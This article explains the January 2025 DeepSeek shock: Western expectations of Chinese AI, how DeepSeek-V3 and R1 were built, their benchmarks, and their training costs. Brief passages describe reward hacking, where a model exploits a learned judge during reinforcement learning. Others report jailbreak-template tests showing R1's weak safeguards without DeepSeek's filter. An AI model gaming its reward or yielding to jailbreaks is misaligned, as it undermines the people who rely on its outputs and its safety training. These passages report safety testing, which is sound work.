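# The DeepSeek shock of early 2025 and Western views of Chinese frontier AI

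## What Western observers expected of Chinese AI before January 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best public model at a far lower price. Investors reacted a week later, and the American chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). The "DeepSeek shock" was the reaction in markets, companies and governments, most of it in the last week of January. The size of the shock depended on what people had believed beforehand. In *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025), Williams wrote that narratives of American AI leadership "collapsed" that month.

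### Terms, companies and chips

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, costly to train, on which companies can build many products, known collectively as the application layer. Familiar examples are the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most American frontier models ran only on their makers' servers, and business customers paid by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than an average English word. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model processes information, so that anyone can download and run it, but may keep the training data and code private. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which helps most with mathematics and other multi-step problems.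 OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

The leading American developers in late 2024 were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and of these only Meta released the weights of its main models, the Llama series. In China the best-known developers were big internet companies: Alibaba with its Qwen models, Baidu with Ernie, TikTok's owner ByteDance with Doubao, and Tencent. They competed with startups such as Zhipu AI, Moonshot and 01.AI. The state-run Global Times reported that China had over 200 LLMs (Lim 2024, *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*). DeepSeek was unusual among the startups because it put research ahead of products and its funding came from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that had spun it off in May 2023.

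In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by making weaker versions for Chinese buyers. The H800 had the computing power of the unrestricted H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, a disadvantage when thousands of chips train one model together. By January 2025 only a later variant, the H20, was still available to Chinese developers (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek Debates*). Chinese companies kept the chips they already had, including 10,000 Nvidia A100s that High-Flyer had bought in 2021. So the controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies without cutting them off from it.

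### How China came to look years behind

The low opinion of Chinese AI was fairly new. In July 2019, Vanian (2019) reported in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* that conventional wisdom had China close to leading the world. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China turned investor, made an influential version of that case in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He argued that AI had moved from an era of discovery, in which whoever makes the breakthrough has a huge edge, to an era of implementation. At a conference held by Fortune (2018), he said the race was over "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better." He told IEEE Spectrum in *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* that the algorithms were well known by then and that success depended on speed, execution, capital and data, in all of which China had the advantage. His example was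 Tencent's app WeChat, which had no single breakthrough like the iPhone but became excellent because its makers kept adding features and dropping the ones that failed.

Lee meant this as a forecast of Chinese success. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that discovery was not over, and the same division of labor (Americans invent, Chinese apply) became a reason to expect China to trail. The economist Stephen Roach (2023) wrote in May 2023 that China had long counted on its abundant data and limited privacy protections. He argued that language models thrive on a free flow of ideas, which left China's leaders with a dilemma.

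Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) gave the fullest statement of the new view in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023. They reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken with put Chinese LLMs at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They expected the lag to persist because they thought Chinese labs mostly reproduced and adjusted research from abroad, and would probably slow down if the leading labs did.

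Their evidence was a series of embarrassments for Chinese developers. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented WuDao 2.0 as having ten times the parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3, but the system combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched Ernie Bot with only prerecorded examples, and early users found that it stumbled on basic math and translation. Seven months after Stanford researchers published a survey of foundation models, the Beijing academy produced a long survey of the field, and a Google researcher found that large sections of it were plagiarized. These cases were a fair basis for a judgment in mid-2023, but they provided little evidence about DeepSeek, which was then a few weeks old. The three authors also allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner."

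Western observers expected chips and censorship to slow progress in Chinese AI. Among the Chinese LLMs they had studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese ones. They also repeated a Chinese chief executive's joke that the country's models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989 and the Tiananmen Square protests. Developers had only crude methods for keeping a model off a topic, so a company that feared punishment would have to make its model less useful overall. Beijing had also drafted a rule requiring both training data and output to be "true and accurate," which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots.

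Toner, Xiao and Ding were arguing against people who sounded much more worried. Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned the Senate in May 2023 that regulation could slow American industry and let China move faster, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called the American position "relatively precarious." But these warnings were about losing a lead, and hardly anyone on either side of the debate over regulation was saying that the United States had already lost it.

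### Two forecasters who changed their estimates

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and later chairman of the US National Security Commission on AI, gave estimates often enough that readers can follow the consensus through them. He had once been among those alarmed by China's progress in AI. A critique in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, cited *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a report he wrote with the Harvard scholar Graham Allison, as an example of analysis that overstated the challenge by focusing on Chinese research.

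After ChatGPT's release, Eric Schmidt put China further behind than he had before. In 2023, after his first visit to the country in three years, he told TIME that it was two to three years behind. At Harvard that October, he put the gap at "a couple years" and cited China's lack of advanced chips and Chinese-language training data, but he also predicted that China would eventually win (The Harvard Gazette, 2023). On 7 May 2024, he told Bloomberg that the American lead was probably two or three years, "which in my world is an eternity" (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*).

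In an interview with Nathan Gardels the same year, *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, Schmidt said essentially all the work he had seen on his latest trip to China started from Western open-source models. His description of the chip controls has proved more accurate than his figures. He saw the controls as a "cost tax" that would delay China without stopping it, because a developer can do the same training with a larger number of slower chips.

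Schmidt then reversed himself, saying at Harvard on 18 November 2024 that the United States was falling behind. He said that he and others had always known that software leaks, but had expected to hold China back by limiting its hardware, which had worked for a time (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). A month later he said on ABC that China had caught up within six months, according to Quartz. The models that changed his mind seem to have been Alibaba's Qwen and a second model, probably Tencent's Hunyuan, rather than DeepSeek's. He named the two in a Bloomberg podcast, of which CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* has a rough transcript.

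His earlier figure for the gap was probably too high, since Chinese AI is unlikely to have gone from "an eternity" behind to level in half a year. He attributed the change partly to Chinese firms building powerful chips of their own, but DeepSeek was training on Nvidia's.

Lee had founded 01.AI, which gave him better information and a stake in the answer. In May 2024 he expected to be "steps behind" when OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived, and he told Rai (2024) that his company would concentrate on affordable models instead of giant ones, which he compared to a spaceship, amazing but of doubtful use for a trip from Sacramento to San Francisco. By September he estimated that the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind and weaker ones about 15, according to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*. In October, while launching a new model, he put the gap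 at five months, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). That figure deserves some skepticism because he was promoting a product, but even the September range was far below what Schmidt had been telling American audiences in the spring. Lee's view of the division of labor had not changed since 2018, and he still thought it "inevitable" that China would build the world's best AI apps.

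### The signs of 2024

On 6 May 2024, the day before Schmidt's "eternity" remark, DeepSeek released an open-weight model called V2. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens, roughly a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Chinese competitors cut their prices within days. ByteDance priced its best Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of one Qwen model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, as BusinessLIVE (2024) reported, and hours later Baidu made two of its lighter models free for business users.

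Western readers could follow this price war closely without learning who had started it. Lim's account in *Fortune* starts the sequence of price cuts with ByteDance and does not mention DeepSeek. The Star's *Alibaba sparks China AI price war with spate of steep discounts* (2024) gave Alibaba the leading role and quoted an analyst who thought it was probably responding to ByteDance. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet Waves that July that his company had started the war by accident. He said he had priced V2 slightly above cost and that ByteDance was the first to match the price with a flagship model. The dates support his account, though he had an interest in telling it that way.

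A few specialists noticed V2's engineering at once. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, published by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis on 7 May, estimated that V2 had taken a fifth of the computing power of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a twentieth of GPT-4's. They calculated that DeepSeek could earn gross margins of 70% or more if its servers were always busy, so its low price was not necessarily a subsidy. They also rejected the slipstream theory, writing of DeepSeek, "They did not copy what Western firms did." DeepSeek's researchers had redesigned attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it, so that it needed far less memory. Patel and Nishball did notice V2's censorship, but the model was still better than Llama 3 70B at code and mathematics, where political censorship hardly matters.

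Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came to a similar view a week later. In *Import AI 372*, Clark (2024) took V2's training on H800s, the weakened chips, as a sign that China had many teams capable of real invention despite the export restrictions. He wrote that "Made in China" would become a thing for AI models, as it had for electric cars and drones.

Neither text forecast what happened in January. Clark compared V2 with other open models, and Patel and Nishball described it as "not so far off" GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old. All three writers had identified an original and unusually efficient team, but they did not claim that China had caught up.

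In the Waves interview, which the newsletter ChinaTalk later translated in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, Liang himself guessed that the best Chinese developers needed about four times the computing power of the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model design and training methods and the other to less efficient use of data. He said the real gap was between originality and imitation, not the one or two years people often cited. V2 had surprised Silicon Valley, he said, because "it was a Chinese company joining their game as an innovation contributor." His interviewer treated it as common knowledge that Americans invent and Chinese apply. That belief was evidently as common in China as in the West, which makes it harder to attribute to Western condescension alone.

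The clearest warning came on 20 November 2024, two days after Schmidt's reversal at Harvard, when DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online. The company said the model matched o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1, on two sets of mathematics problems. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also judged the two models comparable. OpenAI had announced o1 in September, so DeepSeek was about two months behind on this kind of task. Anyone could test the preview online, with a limit of 50 messages a day. According to The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China*, users could watch the model's reasoning, while OpenAI showed only a summary, and DeepSeek promised to release the model openly but gave no date. Soon afterwards, ChinaTalk introduced its translation of the interview by calling DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch."

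In December DeepSeek followed with V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. Patel and colleagues later agreed that V3 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, but added that GPT-4o dated from May 2024. The lag was therefore about seven months, well within the range Lee had given in September.

Little of this reached people who followed China more closely than they followed AI models. A December article in The Diplomat (2024) still described a China that seemed to see itself as far behind. It cited reasonable evidence. The Chinese military was using Meta's Llama instead of a domestic model, and Chinese-language users on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, preferred Google's and OpenAI's models to 01.AI's. But the article called 01.AI China's top performer and left DeepSeek off its list of companies that had "blazed ahead", which included Tencent,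 Alibaba and Zhipu.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote on January 31 that they had been discussing DeepSeek for months and that the American public "has not cared." Stanford HAI distinguishes the analysts who had watched the company from participants in the wider American discussion, who did not expect its success. American Affairs blames a persistent myth that Chinese companies can only copy, which too many Americans believed despite the available evidence. Lee was about right on the size of the gap but misjudged what it consisted of. He told Reuters in March 2025, in an interview that The Standard published, that until DeepSeek he had thought China was six to nine months back and "behind in everything." He now believed that it had pulled ahead in some areas, such as infrastructure software engineering.

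## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: how they were made, how well they performed and what they cost

Most of the infrastructure engineering that impressed Lee went into V3. R1 has the same architecture and number of parameters. To make it, DeepSeek took V3's base model, which had learned only to continue text, and trained it further, mostly on problems with known answers. This extra training took about a twentieth of the chip time used for V3. The famous cost figure therefore covers V3 but not the extra training behind R1's famous test scores.

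### How V3 saved computing power

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. A dense model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all of them. Each of V3's 61 layers except the first three contains 257 small networks, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a routing step picks eight of the other 256 according to how well they match the token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The computation needed for training grows with the number of parameters in use, so each token took roughly an eleventh of the computation it takes in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

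If routing sends most of the tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which somewhat reduces quality. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's chance of being selected, lowering it when the expert received too many tokens and raising it when it received too few. In a trial, a model with 229 billion parameters scored 46.3 on a standard programming test with this method, against 40.2 with the penalty.

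Attention normally needs a stored record of every earlier token, and on long texts this record fills up a chip's memory. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed version with only 576 numbers and computes the rest from it. This helps most when people are using the model, because each chip can serve more of them at once. Compression also adds arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, calculated that V3's attention needs about as much arithmetic as its parameters do once a text reaches 5,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B reaches that point at around 50,000 tokens.

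DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can make the values around it round to almost nothing. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, so an outlier affects only its own group. They also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when adding 8-bit products, so they moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (the measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

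These savings would have helped on any recent chip, but the work on communication addressed the H800's particular weakness. V3's experts are spread across many chips, so tokens have to travel between chips in nearly every layer, and DeepSeek found that moving data would take about as long as computing. Epoch AI estimated that if all this traffic went over the slower network between machines, just one of the several transfers would take more than 11 days, and all of them together could take longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the work so that the chips compute on one batch while data for another is in transit. They also reserved 20 of each chip's processing units for communication alone.

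There is some dispute about how much of this was new. DeepSeek had already used the compressed attention in V2, and Patel and colleagues noted that leading American labs had been training in 8 bits for some time. They still credited DeepSeek with innovations that those labs had not yet achieved, and expected Western developers to copy these innovations almost immediately.

### R1-Zero and learning from checkable answers

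Developers commonly teach a model to reason by showing it solutions that people have written. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say they suspected that these solutions would limit the model, since people often leave out the checking and rethinking that led them to an answer. They instead gave V3's base model problems, let it write its reasoning in any form, and rewarded it according to the final answer. This produced R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1.

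The reasoning problems in DeepSeek's training set consisted of 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A simple rule compared the model's final number or letter with the known answer, and a program ran its code against test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, and the model earned an equally weighted one for putting its reasoning and its result in separate marked sections. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. They also avoided using another neural network to judge reasoning, because a model in long training tends to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

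The learning algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in 2024. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares them with each other. Each answer receives an "advantage", a number that determines how strongly the training step encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

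DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers, but a group of four is enough to show how the method works. If only the first of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The training step then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If two of the four are right, the advantages are 1 and −1, so a success counts for more when it is rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero because there is no difference to learn from. The reward for format doesn't change the advantages if all four answers earn it, because a constant added to every reward cancels out.

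To keep the model from changing too quickly, the algorithm also caps the effect of any single update and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward from a half-finished answer. This is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later contradict what it first wrote. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead and needs no second model. When the researchers compared the two methods on a small model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO mainly saved memory and computing time. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) says that in GRPO the model scores its own attempts using estimates. This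 is a little misleading, because fixed rules scored the answers to reasoning problems.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" appeared five to seven times as often. The model also began to stop partway through a solution and start over. Guo and colleagues call one such passage an "aha moment" and present it as a strategy that nobody had taught the model.

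There are reasons to discount this somewhat. "Wait" became common only after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer, after which both length and accuracy jumped. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning from the web. The researchers say it could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picked out the good ones. Size mattered too, as early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed because the models fell into repetition as their answers got longer.

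### The stages that made R1 readable

R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning and was weak at tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model and trained it in four stages.

The researchers began with a few thousand examples, which they made by collecting correct answers from R1-Zero and having V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a consistent conversational style. They trained the base model on these examples, then applied reinforcement learning as before, with an additional reward for staying in one language. Next they had the improved model write solutions to a large set of problems and kept the correct ones, about 600,000. They added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and answering factual questions, and trained the original base model again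 on all of these examples. The last round of reinforcement learning combined reasoning problems with general requests, for which separate reward models estimated how helpful and harmless the answers were. The researchers used these estimates only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because in longer runs the estimated reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

After training on the first examples, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Later stages raised its score to 74.0%, then 78.1%, and finally 79.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, R1-Zero had scored 24.7 and R1 reached 87.6. But making the model more readable lowered some other scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8%, as high as o1, while R1 scored 71.5%. R1 also did worse than R1-Zero on problems from China's high school mathematics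 olympiad.

R1 says "I" much more often than R1-Zero, which usually wrote "we" or used no pronoun. DeepSeek made this change because it wanted users to find the reasoning engaging, and the change matters for how people later saw the model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it may lead users to trust R1 more than they should, and they attribute the model's vivid thinking aloud to their own engineering choices rather than to humanlike intelligence.

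DeepSeek then used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. An Alibaba Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation, but only 47.0% when the researchers instead applied reinforcement learning directly to it for over 10,000 steps. For a small developer, copying a strong model's reasoning was cheaper and more effective than repeating DeepSeek's method.

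### How R1 compared with o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China, so DeepSeek and OpenAI may have tested their models under different conditions.

| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | contest mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
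| MATH-500 | mathematics problems (%) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | programming contests (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench | recent programming problems (%) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages (%) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
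| MMLU | general academic knowledge (%) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | reading comprehension (F1 score) | 91.6 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts (%) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 each lead on five of the ten tests. Most of the differences are small, and the clearest ones favor o1, which correctly answered many more questions about obscure facts and was better at editing code. Reasoning training roughly doubled V3's scores on contest mathematics and recent programming problems but did much less for practical software work. Guo and colleagues had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking the answers takes a long time.

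Epoch AI judged R1 and o1 comparable for most purposes but thought o1 was probably slightly better, since companies tend to publish results that flatter them. Patel and colleagues were right that R1 was as good as o1 at reasoning but not at everything. They overstated their case when they complained that DeepSeek did not mention benchmarks on which R1 was not leading, since o1 is ahead on half of the tests in DeepSeek's own comparison.

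Two further results are harder to dismiss as selective. AIME 2025 took place after R1's release, so its problems could not have been in R1's training data. R1 solved 75% of them and o1 solved 80%. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini in the Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers.

However, R1 had not caught up with the best American models. OpenAI had published results for o3, a much stronger successor to o1, but had not yet released the model. Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. Patel and colleagues noted that it was cheaper than R1 and did better on the benchmarks that Google had reported. Three benchmarks are limited evidence, but they suggest that R1 became famous partly because it was Chinese.

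R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and it sometimes reasoned at length about easy questions. Including examples in the prompt usually helps a language model, but it consistently made R1's answers worse.

R1's safeguards were weak without DeepSeek's external filter. DeepSeek tested them with 2,232 templates for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the harmful questions, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o and 12.1% for o1. With the filter, R1's rate fell to 4.3%. The filter flags suspicious conversations by keyword and has V3 review them, but it is part of DeepSeek's online service and does not come with the downloadable weights.

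### The price and the license

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much and the same as it had charged for o1-preview. Epoch AI thought that most of the gap came from OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's very thin one, not from a difference in what the models cost to run. Patel and colleagues also believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain market share, although their firm had thought that V2 could be profitable at an even lower price. Neither they nor Epoch AI had DeepSeek's accounts, and the low price alone does not show how efficient R1 was.

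DeepSeek released R1, R1-Zero and the six smaller models under the MIT License, a permissive software license that lets anyone use, change and sell the material. A company could therefore run R1 on its own servers without paying DeepSeek or sending it any data. Guo and colleagues write that they are also releasing the training data, but their paper has only "xxx" where the web address should be.

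### Peer review and replication

The January paper was DeepSeek's own account of its work. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement. Science News reported in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that AI companies rarely let outside scientists examine their models in this way. The supplement includes a table of R1's training costs and describes V3's training data. DeepSeek acknowledges there that some of the web pages in the data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which is relevant to the later allegation of copying.

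The peer reviewers did not retrain the model, so the better evidence for the method comes from people who tried it on a small scale. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and other researchers at Berkeley applied it to a 3-billion-parameter model and a number puzzle. The model learned to check and revise its attempts, for less than $30 of computing. When the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*, the AI researcher Huan Sun told *Scientific American* that R1 had been "quite influential" and that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might owe something to it.

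Other work supported the more skeptical reading of the "aha moment". Zichen Liu and colleagues found in March 2025 that V3's base model showed this kind of self-correction before any reinforcement learning. They also traced part of the growth in answer length to a flaw in GRPO, which penalized long wrong answers too lightly.

DeepSeek tested its reinforcement learning method on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that could not have learned from o1's reasoning because it came out in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained in the ordinary way. The method therefore works without o1's reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show whether R1 itself learned from it.

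### Where the $5.576 million comes from

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for each H800 GPU. The training took 2.788 million GPU-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 for an extension that lets the model handle longer texts, and 5,000 for final tuning. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 GPUs, so the figure estimates what renting the computing time would have cost rather than what the company paid.

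Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true number. Epoch AI tested this by estimating how much computing a model of V3's design should need. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's cluster could in theory have performed more than four times as many in the 55 days the run lasted, so its chips were doing useful arithmetic at about 23% of their maximum speed.

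That rate is unimpressive, which makes DeepSeek's reported hours more believable. If the company had reported only half the true hours, its chips would have been running at about 11%, which would be hard to reconcile with all its work on communication. Epoch AI considered such underreporting implausible and was more puzzled by why the run had cost so much. The check relies on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens, which nobody can determine from the published weights. But 14.8 trillion is normal for a model of this size, and anyone can inspect the model's design.

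R1's share of the cost was unknown in January 2025 because the first version of the paper didn't include it. Epoch AI guessed about $1 million. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, DeepSeek reported 101,000 H800 hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1, which comes to $294,000 at $2 per hour. Epoch AI's guess was the right order of magnitude partly by luck, because two errors largely canceled out. It had assumed about 65,000 answers per training step when the real number was 512, but the chips must also have worked far less efficiently during reinforcement learning than it expected.

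Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left the figure out on purpose, because it would have revealed more chips than the company's account implied. The later disclosure doesn't support this, since DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 chips, a quarter of the number it had used for V3.

The two figures total about $5.9 million. The $294,000 for R1 excludes the cost of the base model, which accounts for about 95% of the total.

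### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek stated plainly in its report on V3 that the total excluded "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". An ablation experiment changes or removes one part of a design to see what difference it makes. DeepSeek made no claim in the report about salaries, data or the purchase of chips. The press then reported the "$6 million" training run as the cost of DeepSeek's AI as a whole, and investors compared it with the budgets of entire American companies. Patel and colleagues likened this to mistaking one item in a product's bill of materials for the cost of the product.

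The omissions are large. A team had spent several months on compressed attention alone, by their account. The R1 researchers tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through possible solutions as chess and Go programs do, but gave up on both. They also ran preliminary experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips, which the $294,000 does not appear to include. V3's figure also seems to omit the development of an early R1-series model, whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. The 5,000 hours for final tuning can hardly cover that work, given that R1-Zero later took 101,000.

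The best-known estimate of the company's whole stock of chips comes from Patel and colleagues, who believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, so most of the rest would have been H20s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two used them for trading, serving customers and research. The analysts put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Some articles from early 2025 give $1.3 billion for the servers, but $1.6 billion is the figure to use because it appears in the text that SemiAnalysis had online in April 2026.

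These numbers are much less certain than DeepSeek's. Patel and colleagues present them as beliefs based on their own model of the chip market. They say they are confident only of a much more modest claim, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Even that figure rules out the idea that DeepSeek was a low-budget operation or a hedge fund's side project.

Treating the $1.6 billion as V3's cost would be just as wrong, because servers last for years and do many jobs. The rental price of $2 per hour also already includes a share of what they cost to buy. A fairer comparison prices the whole fleet at the same rate. Running 50,000 chips for a year at $2 per hour each comes to $876 million, or about 157 times the cost of V3's training run. That ratio is a little too high, because an H20 is worth less than an H800, but it gives an idea of how small a share of an AI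 company's computing goes into the run that produces the model.

### Comparing like with like

The $5.576 million for V3 is best compared with the cost of other companies' final training runs. Stanford's annual AI Index has estimated those costs, based on the hardware used and the price of renting it, at roughly $80 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $190 million for Google's Gemini Ultra and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. By these estimates, the three runs cost 14 to 34 times as much as V3's.

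Part of that gap comes from the assumed price of a GPU-hour. Meta reported that the largest Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, this would cost $62 million rather than $170 million, and the ratio to V3's cost would fall from about 30 to 11. Llama also has about 11 times as many active parameters as V3, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. So the saving over Llama is real, and V3's mixture-of-experts design is enough to account for nearly all of it. The other innovations helped make V3 the better model for the money and helped DeepSeek get acceptable speed from restricted chips.

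Patel and colleagues argued that the saving was ordinary, because the cost of any given level of capability falls quickly anyway. They cited estimates that the computing required falls fourfold every year, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the rate may be tenfold. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 21 months before V3. By a rough calculation, a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $7 million by December 2024 at a fourfold annual decline, or about $1.4 million at a tenfold decline. V3 cost $5.6 million and was better than the original GPT-4, so it was somewhat ahead of the fourfold trend and may have been behind the tenfold one.

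The argument works less well for more recent models. Llama 3.1 was only five months older than V3, and the two trends predict a saving of about 1.8 or 2.6 times over that period, far less than the actual 11. But Meta had chosen a dense design and was not the most efficient American developer. A better comparison is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 roughly matched and which cost tens of millions of dollars to train. It first came out in June 2024, and half a year of progress would explain a saving of two or three times. The actual saving was probably larger, but "tens of millions" is too vague to be sure.

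On this evidence V3 was on the trend or moderately ahead of it, far from the break with the past suggested by comparing $6 million with billions. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency, but this is hard to verify because those labs do not publish their training costs. Patel and colleagues granted that DeepSeek was the first to reach this combination of cost and capability, but told readers not to be shocked if costs fell another fivefold by the end of 2025.

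## The last week of January 2025: app charts, share prices and political statements

DeepSeek published V3's training cost in late December, about a month before investors sold Nvidia's shares over it. By the sell-off on 27 January, R1 had been public for a week, including four full days of trading on American exchanges. Investors had the facts well before then, and the main change was that more people were paying attention.

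### From the release to the top of the app chart

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, when American stock markets were closed for a public holiday and Donald Trump's inauguration dominated the news. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and others to build data centers. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that Google searches for "DeepSeek" in the United States jumped on the day of the release and then climbed steadily until 28 January.

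DeepSeek's phone app had been in Apple's US store since 10 January, at first with only the V3 model. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post that the app became popular only after the company added R1, which was free to use without limits. OpenAI offered o1 only to paying customers, so for many people R1 was the first reasoning model they had used.

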